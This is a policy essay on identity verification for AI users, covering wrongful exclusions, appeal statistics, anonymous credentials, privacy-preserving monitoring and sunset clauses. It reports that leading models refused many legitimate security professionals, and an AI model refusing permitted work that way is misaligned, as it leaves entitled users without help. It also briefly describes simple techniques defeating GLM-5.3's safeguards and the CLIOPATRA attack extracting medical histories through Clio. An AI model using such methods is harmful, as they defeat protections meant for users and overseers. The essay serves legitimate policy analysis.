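ID checks turn away some people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no official ID, or one that the company refuses. Others hold a passport from a country the company doesn't serve, even though they live elsewhere. Independent security researchers may prove who they are and still fail to qualify for restricted capabilities. The number of people who lose access depends mainly on how many the company checks, and appeals can restore access for some of those turned away. Checks can also widen access when a company would otherwise withhold a capability from everyone.

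### People without an ID that the company accepts

According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from just over 1 billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births were never registered. Claude's terms already exclude people under 18, so an identity check on its users could exclude at most about 400 million more people.

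The real number is probably much lower, because many of these adults already have trouble getting online. In many developing countries, about 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card. An ID check would most affect people who have found another way to get online, such as using a relative's phone.

In Sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% of adults have an ID, and in nine countries the share is below 70%. In 12 developing economies, men are significantly more likely than women to have an ID, and the gap is largest in Niger, at 20 percentage points. If American or European lawmakers required checks and a company applied them worldwide, many of the people excluded would be unable to vote for those lawmakers.

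An ID card may not be enough either if its holder has no digital record of their identity. A contractor can inspect the card for signs of forgery but may have no official database to compare it with. The World Bank's *Global Dataset*, an older count, found that at least 1.1 billion people had no such record.

Anthropic also refuses temporary paper IDs, and an expired or damaged document can fail the check. A driver waiting for a replacement licence may have no other ID. The ban on digital IDs probably excludes fewer people, since most people with an ID on their phone presumably have a physical card too.

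The check can also fail at the selfie, where face-matching software can refuse a passport's rightful owner (a false non-match) or accept somebody else (a false match). Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). False-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three, though with lower-quality border photographs they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

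Face-matching software shuts out legitimate users only when it fails to match them to their own photo, an error called a false non-match. The largest differences between groups in that test were in the errors that let impersonators through. But a threefold difference in false non-matches still matters if the software refuses 1% of one group and 3% of another. Developers have improved their algorithms since 2019, so a regulator would need current refusal rates for each group to judge Persona's software.

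### Russian passport holders suspended from Claude

In October 2026, several Russian citizens reported that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts immediately after they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram. One user was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He used a paid subscription for work, and Anthropic had charged him two days before the suspension. Others with Russian documents wrote from Georgia and Armenia.

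Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the suspensions. Anthropic's rules do not mention citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that the rules exclude people physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China, companies registered there, and those companies' employees anywhere in the world. They also exclude companies in which people or organisations from such countries hold a controlling stake.

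A passport cannot establish any of these facts. Under the rules, a Russian in Wellington may use Claude if they work for a local company but not if they work remotely for a Moscow company, and their passport would look the same in either case. A New Zealand driving licence would be better evidence of residence, but a recent arrival may not have one, and the licence would not show who employs them.

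The suspensions may have other explanations. A user in Georgia published a message, apparently from Anthropic, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations but named no specific violation. Anthropic also bans accounts created from unsupported locations, so someone who signed up in Russia through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, could lose the account even after emigrating. Meduza found that some people with Chinese passports had passed the check, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't ban all citizens of unsupported countries. Still, the timing suggests that the Russian passports contributed to the suspensions, perhaps by prompting Anthropic to look more closely at the accounts.

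At least one of the suspended users appealed without success. An accusation that doesn't specify what the user did is hard to answer. A company has a reason to be vague, because details about its detection methods would help people evade them. But it could tell users whether the problem was their location, employer, age or prompts without revealing much about those methods.

### Security researchers who lost Daybreak access

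Individuals need a paid plan as well as a genuine ID and a hardware key to join OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which is not available in every region. Most independent researchers can get no further than the Blue tier, however skilled they are.

Some researchers fit neither the individual nor the organisational route. Individual members must turn on a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI does not offer on employer-managed accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one researcher reported having access since April through a work address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, so the researcher opened one and completed Persona's check, but OpenAI refused access.

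In August 2026, members OpenAI had already approved began to report that they had lost access. One user in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had qualified on 11 August and lost access on 19 August. Another had access for only a day. OpenAI blamed these removals on its own technical fault, which it said had affected "a limited set of users". Several users wrote that the new check would not start or rejected them, and some said they could not try again after three failures.

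*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a user's account of losing access after more than a month as a member. Support confirmed that a fault at OpenAI had caused the loss and advised the user to reapply. When the new application failed, support said that it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result.

Another user in the thread about failed verification asked OpenAI to confirm that it had correctly recorded the result from Persona. Support repeatedly answered that retries and appeals were unavailable. The user was asking for a check for clerical error, a much smaller request than reconsidering whether someone is trustworthy, which a company might reasonably refuse to do. OpenAI had also already admitted a fault in its verification process.

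These individual reports cannot be used to estimate how often the check fails, because members who verified again without difficulty had little reason to post. OpenAI now allows another attempt if the verification page offers one, but its support staff still cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

### How many people would errors shut out?

Suppose a company wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate users it checks. It would shut out 2 million people if it checked 100 million legitimate users, but 20,000 if it checked only 1% of them. An appeals process that corrected half the errors would halve both numbers.

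| | Everyone checked | 1% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users checked | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Still shut out after appeals | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The 2% rate is invented, but the comparison holds for any rate that is the same in both groups. Checking fewer people cuts the errors by a factor of 100, while the appeal halves them.

Correcting half the errors would also be difficult. The share corrected depends on how many wrongly refused people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. If 60% appeal, reviewers have to accept five out of six of their appeals to correct half the errors. If the company checked everyone, there would be 1.2 million of these appeals. At ten minutes each, they would take 200,000 hours, or more than 110 full-time employees working for a year. If it checked 1%, the 12,000 appeals would take 2,000 hours, or slightly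 more than one employee. Reviewers would also have to deal with appeals from people the company had rightly refused.

Anthropic's figures for account bans suggest that few people appeal. In the first half of 2025, the company banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). That is about one appeal for every 20 bans, and about 3% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of the year, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, a similar success rate. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier (Anthropic, 2026).

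These figures cover bans for every reason, not just failed ID checks. Many of the accounts were probably fakes whose owners never appealed, and the low success rate could mean that most bans were correct or that reviewers were too strict. But the figures show why a company should not treat a lack of appeals as proof that it makes few mistakes. If only 5% of the 2 million wrongly refused people in the example appealed, 1.9 million would remain shut out even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

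Repeating the check creates more chances for error. If verified status expired every year and each check had an independent 2% risk of wrongly refusing a legitimate user, that user would have almost a 10% chance of being wrongly refused at least once in five years. In practice, fewer people would be affected, but they would tend to lose access repeatedly because they would have the same worn document or database mismatch at each check.

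### When a check widens access

A count of the people refused access omits those who benefit from the check. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many security professionals were experiencing high refusal rates across leading AI models. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It probably would not have offered that model to anonymous accounts, so without vetting it might have withheld the model from everyone.

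The same argument is stronger for Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would initially restrict the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Without a way to choose those testers, the safer course would have been to withhold the features from everyone, much as Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all users in June when it could not tell which of them were foreigners.

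This does not justify checking people who use a chatbot for homework or letters. They already have access, so a new ID requirement can only take it away, unless the company would otherwise have closed the service to them.

The comparison may also change over time. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes trusted access as a pilot that lets developers keep advanced capabilities while the company adjusts its classifiers for general use. OpenAI wants "very few users" to need the programme. If the classifiers improve enough, ordinary users will get some of these capabilities without showing ID. But a company has less reason to fix wrongful refusals for everyone else if it can send frustrated customers to a vetting page.

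### How a temporary exclusion can have lasting effects

A freelance security tester who loses access for six weeks may miss a deadline and lose the client, even if the account is later restored. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to export their data, including past conversations, but this does not help them finish work that depends on the model.

Approved companies can gain a lead over rivals that are still waiting for access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the first users of an earlier permissive model, introduced in April 2026, would be vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, with wider access to follow. It also quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A vendor that gets such a model several months early can build it into a product and sign up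 customers before its rivals can start. The size of this advantage depends on how long the delay lasts and how easily customers can switch.

OpenAI has tried to spread the benefits of its restricted models beyond the companies it approves. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes partners that use the models on behalf of other organisations, and quotes an executive at the networking company Cisco who is exploring how to build them into its products. This could help a hospital that wants to buy protection. It would do less for a small security firm, which would have to buy the capability from a larger competitor.

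In *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, OpenAI also commits $10 million in API credits through a grant programme. The security companies Socket and Semgrep are among the first recipients. Credits reduce the cost of using a model, but a firm that fails the vetting still cannot use the restricted models.

Exclusion can also make it harder to qualify later. A small, unaccredited testing firm that loses its clients to approved competitors may no longer have the recent client reference or report it needs to enter Anthropic's Red Team tier.

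## Can users be held accountable without revealing who they are?

Users can largely be held accountable while staying anonymous. Cryptography lets people prove that they have passed an ID check, are over 18 or have stayed within a quota, without telling the AI company who they are. The company can also keep out someone it has banned without learning their name. Tracing a user after a serious crime is harder, because the company has no name to give the police. Engineers could build in a key that would let a court recover the name, but then everyone's anonymity would depend on whoever held that key.

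### Signing a token without seeing it

An anonymous credential divides the identity check between two organisations. An issuer, such as a government office or a verification company, checks a person's ID once and signs a digital token for them. The AI company later checks the signature and gives the holder access. A blind signature lets the issuer sign the token without seeing it, so the two organisations cannot match their records of the token to identify the user.

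*Digital identity wallets* (2025), a guide from the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), traces these methods to the cryptographer David Chaum. Chaum compared a blind signature to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature transfers to the paper inside, which the signer never reads.

In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps a third number, 7, secret. Everyone divides the result of each calculation by 33 and keeps only the remainder.

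1. The user picks a token, 4, and a secret blinding factor, 2. They cube the blinding factor to get 8, multiply it by the token, and send the issuer the result, 32.
2. The issuer checks the user's ID and raises 32 to the power of 7. The remainder happens to be 32 again, and the issuer sends it back.
3. The user divides 32 by the blinding factor, 2, and gets 16. This is the issuer's signature on the token.
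4. The user gives the AI company the token, 4, and the signature, 16. The company cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. That matches the token, so the signature is genuine.

The method works because the powers 3 and 7 cancel out. The issuer's calculation turned the cubed blinding factor back into 2, so the user could remove it by dividing.

The issuer saw only the number 32, which doesn't reveal the token. A user with token 17 and blinding factor 4 would also have sent 32, because 17 × 64 is 1,088, which leaves a remainder of 32. Every usable token has a blinding factor that produces 32. So even if an AI company issued the tokens itself, it couldn't match one to a passport from the signature alone.

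The secret 7 in this example is easy to work out because 33 is easily factored into 3 × 11. Real keys use well-chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice. Real systems also scramble the token before signing, because otherwise a forger could choose a signature first and cube it to get a matching token.

### Proving a single fact

A blind token shows that its holder passed the issuer's check. To prove something more specific, such as being over 18, the user needs two things: a credential that contains their date of birth, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Engineers at the Internet Security Research Group, a US non-profit, spent most of 2025 experimenting with such proofs as an alternative to uploading ID images, according to the group's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*.

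The same small numbers can show how a user proves that they have the signature, 16, without disclosing it. The user picks a random number, say 5, cubes it to get 125, and sends the company the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 26. The company then tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for the random number and checks that its cube leaves 26. On tails, it asks for the remainder of the random number times the signature, which is 14 because the product is 80. The company cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, and checks that this matches the remainder of 26 times the token, 4, which is 104 and also leaves 5.

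Someone without the signature can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so they fail half the time. If the user picks a new random number for each round, a cheat will pass all 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. The company never learns the signature because it never sees both the 5 and the 14.

Real credentials use more complex proofs that also hide the token. An age proof would show only that the date of birth the issuer signed was at least 18 years ago.

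### Bans and quotas without names

If every token is new and unlinkable, an AI company can't tell whether today's user is the one it banned yesterday. A pseudonym solves this. EDPS describes pseudonyms that a phone app could derive from details of the service and a hidden identifier in the user's credential. If the app always derived the same pseudonym for Claude, a banned user who returned with a new email address would still be recognisable. The app would derive a different one for ChatGPT, so the two companies could not use the pseudonyms to match their records.

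This was central to *Personhood credentials* (2024), an earlier proposal by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues for telling people from bots. They suggested that an issuer give each person only one credential, which would prove that the holder was a real person without revealing who they were. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone who qualifies with three issuers could get three credentials and still have access after two bans.

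Some services need only a quota. An issuer could sign 100 blind tokens per person per day, and the AI company would keep a list of spent tokens so nobody could use one twice. A more advanced method lets users create their own numbered tickets and exposes anyone who uses the same ticket twice.

*ZK API Usage Credits*, published by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin in February 2026, proposes such tickets for paying AI companies anonymously. The user would place a deposit on Ethereum, the blockchain Buterin co-founded, and could then send hundreds of requests. The company could not use the payments to link these requests to the user or to each other. Because the cost of an answer is not known in advance, each request would reserve a maximum price, and the company would refund the difference. With a $10 deposit and a $1 maximum, a user could make only ten requests without refunds. If each request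 cost 20 cents, refunds would allow 46 requests.

The penalty for spending a ticket twice relies on the equation of a straight line. Suppose the user's secret number is 5 and the slope for one ticket is 3. With each request, the user must send a point on the line y = 5 + 3x, where x is a digital fingerprint of the prompt. If x is 2, then y is 11. Many lines pass through one point, so the company can't work out the secret. But if the user spends the same ticket on a second prompt whose fingerprint is 4, the company also gets y = 17. Only one line passes through both points, so the company can calculate that the secret is 5. Anyone who knows the secret can claim the user's deposit.

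To punish harmful prompts, Crapis and Buterin would have users make a second deposit, which the company could destroy but not keep if a prompt broke the company's rules. The company would therefore gain nothing directly from false accusations, and outsiders could count how often it destroyed deposits. The user's name would stay hidden.

If the penalty is fixed, however, a company that copies Claude's answers on an industrial scale could treat lost deposits as a business expense, while a student might be unable to afford the deposit at all. A harmless user who is wrongly flagged would also lose money and might have to give up their anonymity to contest the decision.

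### The EU's digital identity wallet

The EU's Digital Identity Wallet could make digital proofs of age or nationality common. It is a phone app, free and optional for individuals, that will store official documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Each member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported on 2 December that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, expected almost no country to meet the deadline. The European Commission was still developing the certification requirements.

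The wallet lets a user reveal one item from a document and hide the rest. But the EDPS explains that under the technical standards the EU has adopted, each proof also contains unique values, including the issuer's signature. If the wallet presents the same signature twice, that signature works like a serial number. The wallet could use a fresh copy of the credential each time, but this would make the system more complicated and use more computing resources.

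Fresh copies don't solve the problem if the issuer keeps a record of which signatures it gave to whom. The Spanish data protection authority's *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)* warns that an issuer and a service could combine their records to identify a user, even one who has proved only that they are over 18. A thief who stole both sets of records could do the same.

Zero-knowledge proofs would fix this weakness, but the Commission had not adopted them for the wallet as of EDPS's 2025 guide. Its reported reasons were the limits of current phones, immature technology and a lack of standards. EDPS thought it essential to build in full privacy protection from the start, even if that delayed the wallet, or at least to design the wallet so that this protection could be added as soon as possible.

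The Commission has been testing zero-knowledge proofs in a separate age-verification app built to the same specifications. However, the developers of Yivi, a rival identity app, found that the proofs were switched on only in a demonstration version (*If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken*). *EU Age Control* (Bednar, 2026) adds that platforms do not have to use the privacy-preserving method.

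Digital rights groups warn that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). In *Five problems the Commission must fix in the EU Wallet*, epicenter.works accused the Commission of using detailed rules to weaken a protection in the law itself. Lohninger and Zimmermann told parliament in October that Germany's draft law on the wallet lacked essential safeguards (*Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, 2026). An AI company that relied on the wallet today could collect less data than from a passport scan, but could not promise users that nobody would be able to trace them.

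### Monitoring that reports only totals

Credentials hide who is asking, while aggregate monitoring limits what analysts learn about individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio system uses AI models to summarise each conversation without private details, group similar summaries and describe each group. It drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts might learn that many people are using Claude to write search-engine spam, without reading any of their conversations.

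Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the monitoring system Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. When Clio grouped 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups contained private information. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not an obstacle to this kind of monitoring.

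The privacy result does not hold against a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio and added conversations designed to defeat its protections. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they could extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted answers were almost always correct. The medical conversations were artificial, and the attack reached fewer people as the number of conversations grew.

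Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described possible defences, including tighter access to Clio. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude use through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It reported that hired testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover outsiders who plant conversations, and that wider access gives such people an opportunity and a motive. They want a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any individual, which Clio does not provide.

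Aggregate reports would help a regulator see whether a type of misuse is growing, but they are much less useful for finding a single dangerous person. Clio drops very small groups to protect privacy, so one person planning an attack might never appear in its results. To ban the spam network, Anthropic had to trace the general pattern back to particular accounts, which a company that had promised to keep only totals could not do.

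### How to make a credential expire

An ordinary credential can carry an expiry date, and its holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the date has not passed. A simple blind token cannot work this way because the issuer cannot see what date the user has written on it. Instead, the issuer can sign each month's tokens with a new key, and January's tokens expire when the AI company stops accepting January's key.

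This key rotation can enforce a sunset clause, because the scheme ends unless someone creates the next key. If a law authorised keys only until December 2028, the issuer could not lawfully sign tokens for January 2029 unless the law was renewed. The issuer could also destroy the old private key so nobody could sign more tokens with it. Existing tokens would still work until the AI company rejected them, and outsiders would have to trust that no copy of the key survived. Generating the key inside hardware that does not export it would make it easier to believe that no copy exists.

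Short validity periods also limit the damage if a credential is stolen. EDPS notes that it is difficult to cancel a credential without making its holder traceable, and that some researchers prefer credentials that expire very quickly. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) instead proposes public lists of approved and blocked credentials. Users would prove that their credential was on the approved list and not on the blocked list, without revealing which credential it was.

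Changing the issuer's key very often can weaken anonymity. If an issuer serves 3,000 people a month, a monthly key hides each person among 3,000, while a daily key hides them among only about 100. A dishonest issuer could also use a special key for one person and recognise that person's tokens later. Users' software therefore has to check that everyone is getting the same public key.

Under the EU's wallet rules, a service cannot refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. A law that made AI companies identify their users would remove this protection for people who use the wallet. If the law expired, wallet users could insist on a pseudonym again, even if the company still preferred a name.

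### Lent tokens, powerful issuers and revealing prompts

A token proves that someone passed a check, but not that the same person is typing. Device binding reduces this problem by tying the credential to a secret key inside the user's phone, so a copied credential is useless without the phone. A fingerprint or face scan can then unlock the phone. However, the secure chips in most phones do not support the signatures that some anonymous credentials need.

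Device binding does not stop people from willingly letting others use their credentials. In a relay attack, a person without a credential forwards the AI company's request to someone else's phone, which answers it correctly. Bednar argues that the EU age app's protocol cannot prevent this. A reseller could do the same with hundreds of phones rented from their owners.

A quota would at least make the reseller recruit more people. Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude involved about 151 million exchanges in three months, or roughly 1.6 million a day. With a limit of 100 requests per person per day, it would have needed credentials from more than 16,000 people, over three times the number of accounts it started with. A large company could probably still get that many. Software developers who legitimately send thousands of requests would also need a higher limit, and copiers would try to qualify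 for it.

Single-use tokens could make such campaigns harder to detect. Anthropic found earlier ones partly by noticing similar prompts across coordinated accounts. If every request arrived with an unrelated token, the company would lose each account's history and have to rely on prompts, network addresses and timing. A lasting pseudonym would preserve that history without requiring the user's name.

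Users still depend on the issuer. Someone without an acceptable ID can't get an anonymous credential any more easily than they can pass Persona's check. A government that issues credentials could refuse them to dissidents or create some for people who don't exist. The issuer's records can also be sensitive. If a credential unlocks only advanced biology tools, a record of who requested one identifies people interested in those tools.

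The conversation may also identify the user. A user who uploads a CV reveals their name, whatever token they used. A former engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, pointed out in a reply to Crapis and Buterin's proposal that a provider could use the length and timing of answers to group requests from the same user. The engineer suggested fixed sizes and prices for requests, which would add perhaps 20% to 40% to the cost. According to another reply in *ZK API Usage Credits*, the opening deposit is public, so observers could discover that someone uses private AI services before that person has asked anything.

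### Should a court be able to reveal the name?

An AI company that accepts pseudonymous credentials can ban a user who describes planning a shooting, but it can't get a name from the credential to give to police. To report the Tumbler Ridge attacker under such a system, OpenAI would have needed to identify them from a payment record, a network address or something in the conversation.

One solution is for the AI company to store the user's name in encrypted form. The user's phone encrypts the name with the public key of an independent body and sends it to the company, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the name on the user's credential. The company cannot read the name. If a court orders its disclosure, the independent body decrypts that one record. Designers can also split the private key between, for example, a court and a data-protection authority, so that neither can identify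 anyone alone.

| Design | Can the company keep out a banned user? | Can it link one user's requests? | Can it help the police find a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID linked to an account | Yes, unless they use someone else's ID | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting pseudonym | Yes, unless they obtain another credential | Yes | Not from the credential |
| Single-use blind tokens | No | Not from the tokens | Not from the tokens |
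| Pseudonym with an encrypted name | Yes, unless they obtain another credential | Yes | Only if the key holders decrypt it |

Supporters of court-ordered identification can argue that victims deserve an investigation and that the prospect of being named deters crime. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal predicted that society would not tolerate anonymous AI agents selling services to each other, and that both agents and users would need know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Decrypting one person's name also intrudes on privacy much less than keeping a searchable database of everyone's passports.

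Opponents can reply that once the key exists, a later government could use it to identify protesters as well as murder suspects, without changing the software. Someone who stole the key could unmask every user whose encrypted name they had obtained. Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues similarly warned in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that storing keys to give police access to encrypted messages would attract attackers. AI companies also serve many countries, and someone would have to decide whose courts could order a disclosure. The EU wallet law adds another obstacle because it generally forbids anyone to obtain data that lets them track how a person uses a credential, unless that person explicitly agrees.

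The encrypted name would clearly improve privacy for a security researcher who must already give Persona a passport, but reduce it for someone who now uses a free chatbot under a made-up name. The case for using it is therefore stronger for restricted capabilities, where companies already identify users and the possible harm is greater.

Even there, it would work better after a crime than before one, because a judge, like OpenAI, might not have found the threat in the Tumbler Ridge case imminent. Allowing faster disclosure on weaker evidence would help in some emergencies but would also unmask more harmless people.

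The power to identify users can expire as well. The independent body could encrypt names with a new key each year and destroy each key two years after its year ended. The names encrypted with that key would then be unreadable, even in copies that had already been stolen. The keys would have to be kept long enough for slow investigations. Eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the police could not have used a key destroyed after six months.

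## Should the duties end on a set date?

If an identity check is meant to keep one dangerous capability away from attackers, the duty to check should normally end on a set date, because open-weight models have recently been catching up within months. An end date for the legal power to impose such checks is harder to justify, since new models bring new capabilities and a legislature may be slow to act again. Both conclusions depend on how fast open-weight models improve and on whether anyone uses the time before they catch up to strengthen defences.

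### Buying time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models, whatever they can do, and restricting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

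Toner therefore expects attempts to keep a capability from attackers indefinitely to become more invasive and less effective. Restriction can still provide an adaptation buffer, the period between the first clear signs of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. In that time power companies can improve their security and health authorities can stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports modest measures that lengthen the buffer, and an ID check on users of a restricted model could be one of them. But once anyone can download an equivalent model, the check no longer lengthens the buffer, even if power companies have not finished improving their security.

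*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer of this kind from Anthropic's point of view. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software exploits on its own, only to vetted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was also good at building exploits. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

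Defenders thus had about four months. But finding a vulnerability is only the first step in fixing it, and the number found doesn't show how many hospitals or power companies had installed a fix by August.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months, not years". They count both open-weight models and those offered to the public through an API as publicly available. ID checks could restrict access to the API models, so the relevant gap here is between closed and open-weight models.

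The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this gap by giving open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on 70 short tasks. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

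The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in *Open-weight models*. The most recent estimate for hacking is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a larger gap on private tests than on public ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, so private results may better indicate how it performs on new problems.

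| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various capabilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
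| *How far behind are open models?* | Various capabilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

These estimates conflict on whether the gap is shrinking, but none exceeds ten months. If the recent pattern held, open-weight models would match the capability that prompted the law long before a sunset date two or three years away.

An average can also hide what a particular model makes possible. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model identified the flaw that a fix repaired and built an attack that could steal passwords from someone who loaded a web page. It succeeded against six Firefox releases. ID checks at OpenAI or Anthropic can no longer keep that capability from someone with $1,000.

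The lag still matters for the newest capabilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A duty covering only the capabilities unique to those models would still provide some protection, although the capabilities it covered would change every few months.

### Learning whether the duty works

Nobody yet has good measurements of how much misuse an ID check on AI users prevents. An end date can limit the harm if the duties turn out to be a mistake.

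Suppose a duty has an even chance of working. It produces a net benefit of 5 units a month if it works and a net loss of 3 units a month if it doesn't. Over three years, a permanent duty has an expected value of 36 units (half of 180, minus half of 108). If lawmakers instead try the duty for six months and renew it only if it works, the expected value is 81 units (half of 180, minus half of 18).

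The extra 45 units come entirely from stopping a useless duty early. A permanent law would do just as well if lawmakers reliably repealed rules that failed, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) observes that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect. The trial also has to produce evidence, because if companies collect no figures on forged documents or returning offenders, lawmakers will know as little at the renewal vote as they did at the first one.

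### Court limits on general data retention in the EU

In the European Union, a time limit can be a legal requirement. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice considered French and Belgian laws that made telecommunications and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, such as whom they contacted and where they were. The court held that governments may not require this even to fight serious crime, but may order it when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the government can extend it if the threat continues. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

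Deleting each record quickly is not enough if the duty to keep records is general and permanent. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law that imposed such a duty, even though companies had to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for only ten.

The 2020 judgment was much more lenient about names. It lets governments require companies to keep the civil identity of all their users without a specific time limit, because a name alone reveals nothing about what the person communicated. By analogy, a duty to log everyone's prompts needs an end date more than a duty to record who holds an account. The analogy has limits because these cases concerned telecommunications records, but prompts can be more revealing than a list of calls. An AI company that stores names with conversations also removes the separation that made the court lenient.

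### Dangers that last, and dangers that return

A short time limit suits hacking better than biology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction became public, anyone, including terrorists, could use it, and nobody could reverse the release. They want an international agreement against releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Scientists who needed those skills could get access through know-your-customer checks.

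If countries kept that agreement, the buffer in biology might last for years, and a duty that expired after ten months would end while it was still useful. AISI's lag estimates don't help set a date for biology, because AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, though Toner criticises them for wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. They and Toner disagree mainly about how much delay restrictions can achieve and how much intrusion that delay justifies. Toner accepts that a buffer could be too short to prevent a catastrophe, for example if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

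Even in hacking, the danger returns with new models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest had stronger security controls and no weakness that AISI had planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first released only to selected partners in June, never did.

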